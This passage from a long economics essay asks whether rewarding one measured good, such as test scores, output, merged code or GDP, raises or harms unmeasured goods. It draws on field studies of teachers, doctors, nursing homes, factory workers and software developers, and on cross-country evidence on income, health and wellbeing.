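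This can't happen if the values of the goods add up and the target values each one correctly. Under the assumptions of *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, the goods still missing from the target end up at their floors whether or not we add another good. The optimiser can therefore keep its old plan, and it will switch only to one that is at least as good.

How widely the theory of second best applies depends on whether basic goods, the things people ultimately care about, interact. *On Lipsey and Lancaster and Wiens on the theory of second best* points out that the theorem concerns the balance between goods and doesn't imply that the best achievable state must differ from the ideal in the amount of every good. The essay also suggests that goods that interact are probably not basic. Bread and butter, for instance, matter because people enjoy eating them together, and that enjoyment may be valuable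 whatever else people have. If the values of basic goods add up without depending on one another, and more of each good is always better, it still makes sense to get as close to the ideal as possible.

The same could be true of health and consumption. An illness can make a holiday less enjoyable, but it may not change what a given amount of enjoyment is worth. A government that could measure health and enjoyment directly might then be able to add them up. In practice it measures income, and the enjoyment people get from their income depends partly on their health.

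## Experiments that reward one task and track the others

A school that pays teachers for their pupils' maths results can find out how this affects science by giving the pupils a science test that doesn't count towards teachers' pay. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, the science results could rise or fall. Researchers have run this kind of check in classrooms, doctors' surgeries, nursing homes, factories and software companies.

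In each study, the researchers recorded the unrewarded outcome, so it was unmeasured only in the sense that the target left it out. The studies therefore test what happens to unrewarded goods, and they are only indirect evidence about goods that nobody knows how to measure, such as a child's curiosity.

### Bonuses for teachers in India

The best evidence that rewarding one good can raise another comes from *Teacher Performance Pay* (Muralidharan and Sundararaman, 2011), which reports a randomised trial in 300 rural government primary schools in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh. In 100 schools, teachers could earn a bonus for improving their own pupils' test scores in maths and language. In another 100, the bonus depended on the whole school's improvement, and the last 100 offered no bonus. The researchers set the average bonus at about 3 per cent of a year's pay.

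After two years, pupils in the bonus schools were 0.27 standard deviations ahead of the comparison schools in maths and 0.17 ahead in language. The average of the two, 0.22, would move a pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 59th. The researchers also tested science and social studies in the third to fifth grades, but these results did not affect anyone's pay. In the first year, they told schools about the extra tests only a week in advance. In the second year, teachers knew that the tests were coming and that they wouldn't count. After two years, pupils in the bonus schools were 0.11 standard deviations ahead in science and 0.18 ahead in social studies.

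One teacher usually takes a class for every subject, so she could easily have cut science to make time for maths. To find out why science improved instead, Muralidharan and Sundararaman compared each pupil's maths and language scores with those predicted from the pupil's earlier results and background. Pupils who had beaten their predictions also did better in science and social studies, and in the second year language mattered more than maths for both. Once they allowed for this, being in a bonus school made little further difference (−0.05 in science and 0.01 in social studies). They concluded that the schools had done nothing different about the unrewarded subjects, and that better language and maths had raised pupils' scores in them.

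This fits the idea that a fluent reader learns more from a history lesson. But if a teacher explained everything more clearly, scores would rise in all four subjects, and the calculation would give much the same result because it would attribute her pupils' science gains to their maths and language scores. The researchers could randomly assign bonuses but not reading ability. Which explanation is right matters if the reward gets stronger, because a teacher with no spare energy can't put more into every subject, but her pupils' reading will still help them with science.

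Teachers seem to have done some of the extra work in their free time. On unannounced visits, researchers found about a quarter of teachers absent and just over 40 per cent actively teaching, in bonus and comparison schools alike. In interviews, 16 per cent of teachers in the bonus schools said they had held extra classes outside school hours, against 5 per cent in the comparison schools. Teachers in the bonus schools were also about twice as likely to mention extra homework, extra classwork and practice tests. Teachers may exaggerate such things, but the pupils of those who reported extra classes did improve more.

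### Prizes for teachers in Kenya

A similar trial in western Kenya had less encouraging results. In *Teacher Incentives* (2010), Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer studied 100 primary schools, half of which a Dutch charity had chosen at random to compete for prizes. Teachers at the schools with the best or most improved results in the district exams won suits, crockery, tea sets or bed linen, worth 21 to 43 per cent of a month's pay. The prizes depended on the average score of all pupils in grades 4 to 8 across seven exams. To stop teachers from encouraging weak pupils to leave, the formula gave absentees 15 marks out of 100 in six of the exams and none in English.

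By the second year, the prize schools were 0.22 standard deviations ahead on this formula. About two thirds of the gain came from getting more pupils to take the exams. Candidates scored 38 on average, so one more average candidate added 23 marks to the school's total in most subjects. The scores of pupils who took the exams rose by about 1.7 marks each, so one extra candidate added as much to the total as that improvement in 14 pupils.

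Glewwe and colleagues also looked for signs that pupils were getting a better education. The dropout rate did not fall. Teachers did not come to school more often or set more homework, but they held more exam preparation sessions. The charity gave its own tests, which did not count toward the prizes, and in the second year the prize schools did no better on them. Most of the charity's questions required a written answer, whereas the district exams were almost all multiple choice. On the few hard multiple-choice questions in the charity's English test, pupils from prize schools did better, perhaps because their teachers had told them never to leave a blank.

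The charity's second-year tests covered English and maths, which both counted towards the prizes. The lack of any gain therefore suggests that the exams had become a worse measure of learning, rather than that teachers had neglected a subject outside the target. The Kenyan prize formula included seven exams, so the trial had no close equivalent of the science and social studies tests in India.

Nothing the researchers recorded got significantly worse, either. They point out that we might have expected some harm if preparing for exams had taken effort away from broader teaching. But their estimates are imprecise. The result for the charity's second-year tests is consistent with anything from a loss of about 0.14 standard deviations to a gain of about 0.11, so it barely excludes a gain as large as the one in Indian science.

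Glewwe and colleagues also cautioned that skill at taking tests may have carried over to the unrewarded subjects in the Indian trial. Muralidharan and Sundararaman had partly addressed this by breaking down the maths and language results by question type. Pupils in the bonus schools gained about as much on questions that tested an idea in an unfamiliar way as on textbook exercises, and in most comparisons about as much on written answers as on multiple choice. This makes it more likely that they really learned more in the rewarded subjects, but the breakdown doesn't cover the unrewarded ones, science and social studies.

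### Care that doctors and nursing homes were not rewarded for

In April 2004 the UK's National Health Service began paying family doctors by results, under the Quality and Outcomes Framework. According to *How do individuals’ health behaviours respond to an increase in the supply of health care?*, the scheme raised doctors' incomes by 25 per cent. Practices earned points for meeting targets, such as those for managing certain diseases. In the second year each point was worth £125, and an average practice could earn up to £68,750 for clinical care.

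*Effect of financial incentives on incentivised and non-incentivised clinical activities* (Doran, Kontopantelis and colleagues, 2011) compared care that earned GP practices points under a reward scheme with care that did not. According to Medical Xpress' *Study raises concern over 'unintended consequences' of GP reward scheme* (2011), rewarded care improved significantly in the first year and then levelled off. Unrewarded care stayed on its earlier trend for a year, so a one-year study would have found no neglect. By the third year, it was significantly worse than expected from that trend, possibly because practices were concentrating on patients who brought in money.

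Doran and colleagues report substantial improvements on every indicator between 2001 and 2007, but small detrimental effects on the unrewarded ones relative to the earlier trend. For example, if practices gave an unrewarded check to 60 per cent of the patients who needed it in 2001 and 72 per cent in 2007, when the earlier trend would have led to 75 per cent, patients were better off than before but worse off than they would have been without the scheme.

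The second comparison depends on the projection, because the scheme covered every practice at once and left no control group. In a reply to critics, Doran and colleagues agreed that a trial would have been better. Progress may also slow on its own once most patients are getting good care, so a projection that climbs too fast would make an ordinary slowdown look like neglect. Doran and colleagues replied that their projection was log-linear, not a straight line, but it is still a guess about what would have happened without the scheme.

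Even among the treatments the scheme rewarded, *Incentive payments are not related to expected health gain* found no association between how much a treatment paid and how much health it was likely to produce. A practice could therefore follow the incentives exactly and still spend its time on patients who stood to benefit less than others.

Under the Nursing Home Quality Initiative, the US government published scores for some aspects of nursing home care but not others. Lu (2012), in *Multitasking, Information Disclosure, and Product Quality*, found that the published scores then improved while quality on unpublished measures got worse. The reward for improving the published scores came from customers, who became more responsive to them.

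Lu found no evidence that the homes had cut back on staff or other inputs related to quality. They may have redirected the same employees' attention. A nurse might, for example, spend more time on the problems that appear in the published scores and less on the others. In *How Do Nonprofits Respond to Quality Disclosure?*, Lu found that nonprofit homes responded in the same way as for-profit ones.

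Some nursing home scores may be unreliable because the homes report the figures themselves. *Under pressure* (2019) presents no direct evidence of false reporting but describes it as a strong possibility. False reports could explain an improvement in the published scores, but not the fall in quality on the other measures.

### Speed and quality in Chinese factories

The clearest loss of an unrewarded good was in the quality of work in a field experiment in Chinese factories. In *Testing the Theory of Multitasking*, Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2013) introduced bonuses for how much workers produced. Managers observed only quantity, so the researchers secretly hired inspectors to check quality, and collected more than 2,200 data points on 126 workers.

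The results depended on how workers were already paid. Those on a flat wage produced much more under the bonus, but the quality of their work fell sharply. Those already on piece rates (pay per item) increased their output only slightly, with no detectable effect on quality. In the published version of the article, Hong and colleagues report a statistically significant trade-off between quantity and quality only for workers on a flat wage.

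Workers on piece rates already had a reason to hurry, so they may have sacrificed most of the quality they were willing to sacrifice before the experiment began. That would leave less for the bonus to damage, so the result doesn't show that piece rates protect quality. A researcher who studied only these workers could conclude that rewarding quantity is harmless, even if the switch from flat wages to piece rates had done a great deal of harm.

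### A company that doubled its output of code

Artificial intelligence has recently provided a different kind of test, because it makes writing software much faster without speeding up every other part of the work. Programmers usually submit their changes as *pull requests*, which colleagues review before merging them into the product. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a software company set a goal of using AI tools to double merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026, covering 196,212 pull requests.

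The company came close to its target in the tenth month. Output barely changed when the goal was announced, rose by about 12 per cent when each developer started using AI, and then kept rising as the developer used it more. The additional pull requests were larger than before, so developers didn't raise output by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Extra working days accounted for at most a fifth of the increase.

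Reviewing did not keep pace. Each reviewer handled about twice as many pull requests, automated tools soon checked a larger share of them than people did, and human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. But engineers had to undo or repair merged changes at the same rates as before. This could mean that people neglected reviewing, or that the company had been doing more human review than it needed to catch mistakes.

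He and colleagues also cite research finding that code review spreads knowledge among engineers as well as catching defects. The company could not tell from undone changes or repairs whether its engineers still understood one another's code. If they understood less of it, the company might not notice until it had to change old code whose author had left.

Developers surveyed or interviewed for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) described similar pressure. They reported that the size and number of pull requests strained their attention and led to shallow or missed reviews. But some unrewarded parts of their work improved. Code authors ignored reviewers' comments less often than before they used AI, and reviewers saw fewer repeated mistakes.

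The study by He and colleagues can't separate the effect of the target from the effect of the tools. Developers chose when to adopt AI, and reviewers would have faced more pull requests with or without a mandate. The researchers also describe the company as unusually favourable to AI, so other companies may see smaller gains.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, looked further along the production process, using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. *Commits*, the individual changes that programmers save as they work, rose by a cumulative 40 per cent with tools that complete a line of code, 140 per cent with interactive assistants and 180 per cent with the most autonomous tools. Releases of finished software rose by only 30 per cent. Across four app marketplaces, they found moderately more new apps but no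 increase in total app use.

They attribute this to human bottlenecks, and estimate an elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort of 0.25. Under the formula used earlier for two goods, if the two kinds of effort have equal weight and AI's contribution rises by 180 per cent while human effort stays the same, output rises by only about 24 per cent. Even unlimited AI effort could raise it by no more than 26 per cent. The equal weights are made up, but any such calculation gives a ceiling when the elasticity is below 1.

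Here, strong complementarity limits the benefit. Like the depot manager who runs out of butter, a company that counts only code has no reason to provide more testing and reviewing, whereas a company that counted working products would have one. Demirer and colleagues studied the effects of tools, not rewards, so they do not show which kind of target companies use.

### Why science improved and quality fell

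The cases differ in how the rewarded and unrewarded outcomes affected each other, how much spare effort people had, and how easily they could raise the rewarded outcome without doing anything useful.

| Case | Unrewarded outcome | How the outcomes were connected | Sign of spare effort | Easy way to raise the rewarded outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indian teachers | Better science and social studies | Reading may help with both | Many teachers absent or not teaching | Few, because outsiders ran the tests |
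| Kenyan teachers | No change in dropout, attendance or homework | Exam preparation gave little broader benefit | A fifth of teachers absent | Persuading more pupils to take the exams |
| UK family doctors | Better than before, but below trend | Both took up appointments | Unclear | Choosing patients who earned points |
| US nursing homes | Worse on unpublished measures | Both needed staff attention | Unclear | Possibly false reports |
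| Chinese workers on a flat wage | Much lower quality | Hurrying causes mistakes | Large rise in output | Careless work that managers didn't see |
| Software developers | Less human review, no more repairs | More code to review | A few extra working days | Approving changes without comment |

The connection between the tasks explains much of the difference between India and the Chinese factories. A child can use what she learned in a reading lesson during a science lesson an hour later, but a worker who rushes a seam can't use the time she saved to make that seam neater. Flat-wage workers clearly had effort to spare, since their output rose so much, but the spare effort didn't protect quality because working faster made careful work harder.

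Muralidharan and Sundararaman give another reason why spare effort matters, using a model of a teacher who divides her time between good teaching and drilling for a test. Suppose an hour of good teaching adds 2 units to what her pupils learn, an hour of drilling adds 1, and the bonus leads any teacher to spend one hour on good teaching and five on drilling. Her pupils then learn 7 units. The bonus helps them if she previously taught well for two hours and was idle for the other four, which gave them 4 units, but harms them if she previously taught well for five hours, which gave them 10.

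The bonus is safer when drilling is more like good teaching. If an hour of drilling added 1.8 units, pupils would learn 11 units under the bonus, and both teachers would do better with it. Muralidharan and Sundararaman suspect that both conditions favour the bonus in India, because teachers there do little by default and because exams are so central to schooling that preparing for them isn't very different from teaching well.

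Yet Kenya's teachers also had effort to spare. They were absent about a fifth of the time, and the prizes didn't improve their attendance. Schools had an easier way to raise their scores, because getting another child to sit the exam added far more than a small improvement in teaching did. The Indian programme offered fewer such shortcuts. Teams from outside the school ran the tests, and a pupil who missed the final one counted as having made no progress in the first year and as having fallen back in the second. Every pupil's progress affected the average, so teachers couldn't gain by concentrating only on those near a pass mark. The researchers still found two cases of cheating in the second year, which they excluded.

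The larger reward had the better side effects, contrary to what one might expect. The average bonus in India was 3 per cent of annual pay, or about 36 per cent of a month's pay. In Kenya 24 of the 50 schools won a prize, so the average across all the competing schools was about 15 per cent of a month's pay. Within the Indian trial, individual bonuses raised maths and language scores by 0.28 standard deviations and group bonuses raised them by 0.15. Schools with individual bonuses also did better than those with group bonuses on the unrewarded subjects, though not always by a significant margin.

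These rewards are all fairly small compared with the UK scheme, which raised doctors' incomes by a quarter. In the earlier example, a larger bonus helped discussion only until the teacher's day was full. The Indian teachers, who still had time for extra classes after school, may not have reached that point. Muralidharan and Sundararaman warn that a bonus can be too large as well as too small, but their trial did not test how large a bonus has to be to do harm.

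No single comparison shows which of these differences matters most, because any two cases differ in several ways at once. Glewwe and colleagues say they can't tell whether their results differ from the Indian ones because of the countries, the measurements or the design of the rewards. They suggest that a small reward for the whole school may lead teachers to use easy tricks, while a large individual reward may lead them to teach better. A trial could test this by offering small and large rewards to both whole schools and individual teachers, with the same unrewarded tests for everyone.

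### Goods that nobody recorded

The researchers recorded all these outcomes, so the people setting the targets could in principle have included them. The Indian bonus could have covered science, and a factory could hire its own inspectors. An advocate of complementarity most needs it to hold for goods like curiosity or trust, which nobody has a good way to test.

Unrewarded goods that researchers can easily measure may be unusually likely to benefit, because they often resemble the rewarded ones. A science test resembles a maths test in ways that curiosity doesn't, and a child who has practised reading questions carefully will do better on both tests. Researchers tend to choose unrewarded outcomes that they can measure with existing tools, so the spillovers they observe will include many goods similar to the rewarded ones.

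People may also do better work when they know someone is checking. According to *Government Monitoring of Health Care Quality*, nursing homes respond strongly to an inspection on several core aspects of care, but nearly all of the response disappears as soon as the inspection ends. The secret inspections in China avoided this problem, and they found a sharp fall in quality. In India, the teachers knew in the second year that their students would take a science test, which might have discouraged them from dropping the subject even though their pay didn't depend on the results.

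A teacher may still protect discussion because she enjoys it, whether or not anyone can measure the results, and a child who reads better may become curious about more things. The evidence on science makes this effect on curiosity more plausible, if curiosity depends on reading in much the way science does. If it depends instead on unhurried time with a teacher, the evidence from the Chinese factories may be more relevant.

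## Income, health, knowledge and wellbeing across countries and over time

People who say that good things go together are usually thinking of whole countries, many of which have become richer, healthier and better educated over the same few generations. The best-known defence of the idea comes from the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen, whose *Development as Freedom* (1999) describes development as the expansion of the freedoms that people actually enjoy. In a passage in the Ikeda Center's *Global Citizenship*, he says that economic opportunities, political liberties, good health and basic education are, to a great extent, "mutually complementary". A girl who learns to read, for example, can later follow the instructions on a packet of medicine, keep a shop's accounts, and find out from a newspaper whether the council has misused the road budget.

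Sen called income growth an important means to freedom, but said that freedom also depends on things like schools, health care and civil rights. He warned that the link between wealth and the ability to live as we would like may be weak, and may depend heavily on other circumstances. He saw complementarity as a reason for governments to pursue many goods at once rather than to maximise income. Anyone defending GDP as a target needs the narrower claim that income in particular brings the other goods with it, or that it cannot rise far without them.

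### From income to health

In 1975 the demographer Samuel Preston found that life expectancy rises steeply with income among poor countries and much more gently among rich ones, a pattern now known as the Preston curve. *The Easterlin Paradox at 50* (Oparina, Clark and Layard, 2026) points out that the relation is roughly logarithmic. Each doubling of income therefore goes with about the same number of extra years. If people in a country with $2,000 a head live four years longer than people in one with $1,000, we would expect a difference of about four years between countries with $20,000 and $40,000 too, although the difference in income is twenty times as large.

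The curve doesn't show that income causes health, because healthy people can earn more, and a competent government may provide both clean water and the conditions for growth. In *Wealthier is Healthier*, Pritchett and Summers (1996) tried to isolate the effect of income by using *instrumental variables*, which change income but have no other connection with health. If the world price of copper jumps, for instance, copper-exporting countries get richer for reasons unrelated to their hospitals. If fewer children then die there, the extra money is the likely cause.

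Pritchett and Summers estimated that in developing countries a 1 per cent rise in income eventually lowers infant and child mortality by 0.2 to 0.4 per cent. At that rate, doubling income cuts mortality by 13 to 24 per cent. They calculated that the poor growth of the 1980s accounted for more than half a million child deaths in the developing world in 1990 alone.

The estimate is reliable only if the instruments are valid. If investment were the instrument, and well-run countries both invested more and had better clinics, the estimated effect of income would include some of the effect of the clinics. But even at face value, the effect is modest compared with what countries have achieved by other means. To halve child mortality through income alone, a country would have to become between 6 and 32 times as rich. Preston estimated in 1980 that ten more percentage points of literacy went with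 about two more years of life expectancy, and 10 per cent more income with about half a year. On those figures, a country would need about 45 per cent more income to match the ten points of literacy.

### From health to income

If better health made countries much richer, a government that cared only about income would still have a strong reason to keep people well. Some economists have claimed that the effect is very large. Acemoglu and Johnson (2009) quote a widely cited estimate that wiping out malaria in sub-Saharan Africa could raise the continent's growth per head by as much as 2.6 per cent a year, which would double incomes in about 27 years.

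Acemoglu and Johnson (2007) had already tested the general idea in *Disease and Development*, using an unusually large improvement in health. From the 1940s, new treatments and international public health campaigns spread around the world, and life expectancy in some poor countries rose quickly from about 40 years to over 60. They built an instrument, "predicted mortality", from each country's death rates by disease before the campaigns and the dates when remedies became available worldwide. A country where malaria had killed many people stood to gain a lot from a remedy for malaria, regardless of how its economy was doing. Predicted mortality had a large effect on life expectancy after 1940 and none before, as we would expect if the new remedies caused the gains.

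Acemoglu and Johnson estimated that a 1 per cent rise in life expectancy raised population by 1.7 to 2 per cent. At that rate, a country whose life expectancy rose from 40 to 60 would have at least twice as many people, and would need to produce at least twice as much to keep income per head the same. Better health raised total output by much less than that, so they found no evidence that longer lives had raised income per head.

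Bloom, Canning and Fink (2013), in *Disease and Development Revisited*, objected that this result depends on assuming that a country's health in 1940 had no effect on its later growth. (This is David Bloom, not the Nicholas Bloom of the Mumbai experiment.) The countries that gained most from the new remedies had been the sickest. If a sickly childhood makes people less productive as adults, those countries would have grown slowly for decades anyway, as the children of 1940 went out to work, and the slow growth could have hidden the benefit of the remedies. When Bloom, Canning and Fink added initial health to the model, predicted mortality was no longer significantly related to improvements in health, so the method could not estimate how those improvements affected growth.

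Acemoglu and Johnson (2014) replied with data going back to 1900, a different statistical method and separate estimates of how health affects individual workers. They still found no positive effect on income per head. Other economists, studying other periods and countries, have reported positive effects, negative effects and no effect. I think this makes an income gain as huge as the one claimed for reducing malaria unlikely, but methods this coarse could easily miss a moderate one.

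Better health can help workers in every workplace produce more without raising a country's income per head. If a bakery owner pays for physiotherapy, he has the same number of bakers as before and each can do more. But when a country prevents child deaths, it also has more workers to share the same land and machines.

In this case health, the unmeasured good, improved greatly, while income per head, the measured one, barely changed. The campaigns gave some populations twenty more years of life, but a finance minister who judged the campaigns by income per head would have had no reason to pay for them. Acemoglu and Johnson concluded that campaigns against disease can be highly effective, and doubted only that bad health was the root cause of some countries' poverty.

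### Schooling and cycles of development

In *Dynamic Links between the Economy and Human Development*, Ranis and Stewart describe how economic growth affects "human development", which covers things like health and education, and how human development affects growth in turn. In earlier work with Alejandro Ramirez, they had found strong positive relationships in both directions, using statistics for 1970 to 1992. A country could therefore enter a virtuous cycle, in which educated people make the economy grow and the growth pays for more schools, or a vicious one, in which neither improves. Boozer, Ranis and colleagues again concluded in a later paper, *Paths to Success*, that human development contributes to growth as well as resulting from it.

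Some countries did well on either economic growth or human development but not both. Ranis, Stewart and Ramirez found that this lopsidedness almost never lasted. Countries that began with good growth and poor human development always fell into the vicious cycle, whereas some that began with good human development and poor growth moved into the virtuous one. They concluded that a country that has to choose should put human development first.

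If that is right, a patient government that wanted only growth would have to educate its people and keep them healthy, just as the bakery owner has to look after his bakers. But the pattern could arise even if human development did nothing for growth. Growth rates vary a lot from one decade to the next, for example when the price of oil collapses, while literacy and life expectancy change slowly. A country with poor schools and unusually fast growth will probably have slower growth and still have poor schools in the next decade, which puts it in the vicious group. If a country has good schools and unusually slow growth, its growth will tend to recover, moving it into the virtuous group.

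The strength of each chain also varied between countries. Growth did more for human development where governments spent more on social services and where more girls went to school. Human development did more for growth where investment was higher, and the distribution of income mattered too. Growth therefore improves human development partly because people choose to spend their new wealth on clinics and classrooms, and growth alone doesn't lead them to make that choice.

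### From income to wellbeing

In 1974 the economist Richard Easterlin reported that richer people are happier than poorer people at any one time, but that a population doesn't necessarily get happier as it gets richer. Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers later challenged this with data from many more countries. According to the summary in Gallup's *Economic Growth and Subjective Well-Being*, they found that average wellbeing clearly rises with GDP per head, and they found no point beyond which richer countries stop gaining.

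Among individuals at a single time, life evaluation again rises roughly with the logarithm of income. Oparina and colleagues used the Gallup World Poll, with main data from more than 1.5 million people in 158 countries between 2009 and 2019. The poll asks people to place their lives on a ladder from 0 to 10, with the best possible life at the top. Among people in the same country and year who were similar in age, education, health and other characteristics, those with twice the household income placed themselves about 0.3 points higher.

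Under a logarithmic relation, wellbeing keeps rising with income, but each equal gain takes a larger increase in income. At 0.28 points per doubling, becoming a thousand times as rich adds less than 3 points. This is probably an overestimate, because part of the difference in wellbeing between rich and poor people comes from traits such as temperament that money doesn't change. When Oparina and colleagues followed the same individuals over time in Britain, Australia and Germany, the effect of income was only a quarter to a half as large.

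*Experienced well-being rises with income, even above $75,000 per year* (Killingsworth, 2021) found that happiness rose just as steeply with income above $80,000 a year as below it. The study used more than a million reports from people whose phones asked them how they felt at that moment. In 2010, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the economist Angus Deaton had reported that Americans' day-to-day happiness rose with income up to about $75,000 a year and then levelled off.

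Kahneman and Killingsworth then analysed the data together with Barbara Mellers. In *Income and emotional well-being* (2023), they found that happiness levels off as income rises only among the least happy fifth of people. For that group it stops rising at an income of about $100,000, according to Knowledge at Wharton, while for the happiest group it rises faster above that point. The yes-or-no questions in the 2010 survey had partly hidden this, because someone who has already answered yes can't report feeling even better.

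Whether researchers find a plateau also depends on the line they fit to the data. In 2024, Bennedsen used the same data and put the plateau at about $200,000. Derlin, Keldenich and Knabe (2026), in *Connecting the dots*, noticed that his line jumps at $200,000, as if a person's happiness changed suddenly at that income. When they required the two halves of the line to meet, average happiness kept rising beyond $200,000. The best-fitting bend moved up to $500,000, which is where the data run out because all higher incomes are grouped into a single bracket. They warn that other assumptions about the shape of the line may matter just as much.

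The dispute over a plateau has little bearing on how hard a society should pursue income. Below any plateau, doubling income goes with only about 0.08 of a standard deviation of extra happiness in the Americans' data, so an extra dollar adds very little to a rich person's happiness whether or not there is a plateau. Knowledge at Wharton's *Can Money Buy Happiness for Millionaires* reports that the gap in happiness between the wealthy and people on middle incomes is nearly three times the gap between middle and low incomes. A logarithmic relation would produce a similar ratio, since going from $25,000 to $75,000 takes about 1.6 doublings and going from $75,000 to $2.4 million takes five. The larger gap therefore does not show that money matters more at the top.

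Findings about individuals may not hold for whole countries. If people judge their incomes partly by their neighbours', a pay rise for one person may make her happier while the same rise for everyone does much less. The table shows how average wellbeing changed with GDP per head within countries between 2009 and 2019, in points on the ladder for each doubling of income. The figures are converted from estimates by Oparina and colleagues. The last column adjusts for five "social variables": social support, healthy life expectancy, freedom to make life choices, generosity and perceptions of corruption.

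| Countries, by income | Without the social variables | Allowing for the social variables |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.57 | 0.75 |
| Lower-middle | 1.62 | 1.62 |
| Upper-middle | 0.41 | 0.26 |
| High | 0.40 (not significant) | 0.19 (not significant) |

The figures for poor countries support the optimists, since growth there went with higher wellbeing even if the social variables stayed the same. The data for rich countries are inconclusive, because the margin of error on the last figure runs from a loss of about 0.4 points per doubling of income to a gain of about 0.8. The other rows are also less certain than they look, because few countries doubled their income in those eleven years and several in the upper-middle group were former communist countries that recorded no downturn in the period.

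Among rich countries, the richer ones are clearly happier, but most of the difference disappears after allowing for the five social variables. Perhaps growth makes people happier by paying for health care and reducing corruption, in which case it improves those other goods too. Or perhaps freedom and honest government make countries both richer and happier. Oparina and colleagues say that their data can't distinguish the two explanations. They conclude that rich countries have no strong case for raising household incomes at the expense of health and social support.

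### How closely GDP follows a broader measure

*Beyond GDP?* (Jones and Klenow, 2016) combines consumption, life expectancy, leisure and inequality into a single measure of welfare, expressed as an equivalent amount of consumption. Across 13 countries with detailed household surveys, GDP per head had a correlation of 0.98 with this measure, but the typical country's welfare differed from what its GDP implied by about 35 per cent. In an earlier version covering 134 countries, the correlation was 0.95 and the typical difference was 46 per cent.

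Both figures can be true because incomes differ so much between countries. A discrepancy of 35 per cent is hard to see on a chart where the richest countries have fifty times the income of the poorest, but it is large compared with the improvement most governments can achieve in a decade. France had about 60 per cent of the GDP per head of the United States but about 92 per cent of its welfare, because the French lived longer, had more free time and were less unequal. To match American GDP per head, France would have had to raise its own by two thirds. If the French had done this by giving up their free time and extra years of life, they could easily have ended up worse off.

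The index assumes that leisure and death rates at each age will stay as they are, so it is a poor guide to countries that are changing rapidly. *Air quality in welfare accounting* points out that it also omits pollution, which could make some countries look substantially better off than they are and others worse off. A government that adopted the index as its target would have more reason to protect leisure, but no more reason to protect air quality.

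### A recession that lengthened lives

The recession of 2007 to 2009 reduced output and, in the United States, seems to have reduced deaths as well. *Lives vs. Livelihoods* (Finkelstein, Notowidigdo and colleagues, 2024) compared places the recession hit hard with places it hit lightly. According to ThinkAdvisor's *Great Recession Saved Lives* (2024), each extra percentage point of unemployment lowered a community's age-adjusted death rate by 0.5 per cent. A rise in unemployment as large as the recession's lowered the rate by 2.3 per cent for at least ten years. This amounts to an extra year of life for one in every 25 people aged 55.

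Finkelstein and colleagues attribute most of the fall in deaths during the Great Recession to lower economic activity in the area as a whole. Cleaner air seems to have been an important part of it. People without jobs may also have had more time to exercise and less money for cigarettes, but about three quarters of the deaths avoided were among the elderly. The researchers calculate that recessions do much less harm overall than economists usually assume, and may even leave some older people better off. *The Great Recession Was Good for Health* (Future of Capitalism, 2024) reports their caution that death rates may not reflect other damage to health, especially among the young.

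This is consistent with the finding that income saves children's lives in poor countries. More money improves health a lot where people lack food and clean water, and much less where they have both, while factory smoke harms lungs in either place. Suppose each doubling of income adds 0.28 points to wellbeing, and each extra $1,000 of output per head pollutes the air enough to subtract 0.02 points.

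| Income per head rises from | Gain from income | Loss from dirty air | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 to $10,000 | 0.28 | 0.10 | +0.18 |
| $10,000 to $20,000 | 0.28 | 0.20 | +0.08 |
| $20,000 to $40,000 | 0.28 | 0.40 | −0.12 |
| $40,000 to $80,000 | 0.28 | 0.80 | −0.52 |

Wellbeing peaks at an income of $20,000, so a government that kept maximising output past that point because this had improved life before would make life steadily worse. The loss per $1,000 is made up, and in reality rich countries often spend some of their wealth on cleaner air. But they do so because people want it, and a government that counted only output would not have that reason.

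### Output targets in the Great Leap Forward

In the late 1950s the Chinese government pushed hard to raise industrial output in the Great Leap Forward. In *China's Great Leap Forward or Backward*, An, Li and Yang attribute the resulting disaster to a systemic failure of central planning. The government expected collective farms to be far more productive than they were, so it set an impossible timetable for industrialisation. It moved huge resources from farming to industry and took so much grain from the peasants that they had too little to eat to work properly, and the grain harvest collapsed.

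Between 16.5 and 45 million people died in the countryside during China's Great Famine. In *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961*, Meng, Qian and Yared (2015) show that a shortage of food doesn't explain these deaths by itself. In an earlier version of the paper, they estimated that China produced almost three times as much food in 1959 as its people needed to survive. During the famine, but in no other years, more people died in regions that produced more food per head.

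They blame the way the government collected grain. It based each region's quota on how much grain it expected the region to grow, took a larger share from more productive regions, and couldn't adjust the quotas when the harvest came in. The table shows the effect of such a policy on two invented regions, each of which needs 100 units of grain to survive, when the harvest is 20 per cent smaller than expected.

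| Region | Expected harvest | Quota | Food the plan leaves | Actual harvest | Food actually left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More productive | 300 | 180 | 120 | 240 | 60 |
| Less productive | 150 | 30 | 120 | 120 | 90 |

Together, the two regions still grow 360 units of food, more than the 200 they need, but both go hungry, and the more productive one fares much worse.

Food for peasants was essential to grain output, since starving people can't bring in a harvest. Even a planner who cared only about output should have left them enough to eat, but the Chinese government didn't. So complementarity in production protects an unmeasured good only if the optimiser knows about it and can respond in time. The bakery owner sees at once that a sick baker makes fewer loaves, but China's quotas were based on harvests that never existed, and the government had no way to correct them before people starved.

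This also limits what we can learn from the famine about strong optimisation. Grain output fell, so the government did badly even by its own target. The planners' mistakes and their power to seize grain explain much of the harm, and a better-informed government with the same target might have avoided the famine. But it would have done so for the sake of the harvest, and might still have fed people who were too old to work just as badly.

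### Growing richer and maximising output

Most rich countries got rich without trying to maximise measured national income. Governments began to calculate it regularly only in the 1930s and 1940s, so for most of the history of economic growth nobody could have maximised it. Parents spent their higher wages on food and doctors for their children. Workers campaigned for shorter hours, voters campaigned for pensions and drains, and churches and charities ran schools. Output grew while millions of people pursued these other goals, though their choices often left it somewhat lower than it could have been.

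The difference is clearest with free time. Suppose that people have 16 waking hours a day, and that the value of their lives is their output multiplied by their free hours. If they choose how long to work, they will work 8 hours a day however productive they are.

| Society | Output per hour | Hours worked | Output | Free hours | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor, people choose | 1 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 64 |
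| Richer, people choose | 2 | 8 | 16 | 8 | 128 |
| Rich, people choose | 4 | 8 | 32 | 8 | 256 |
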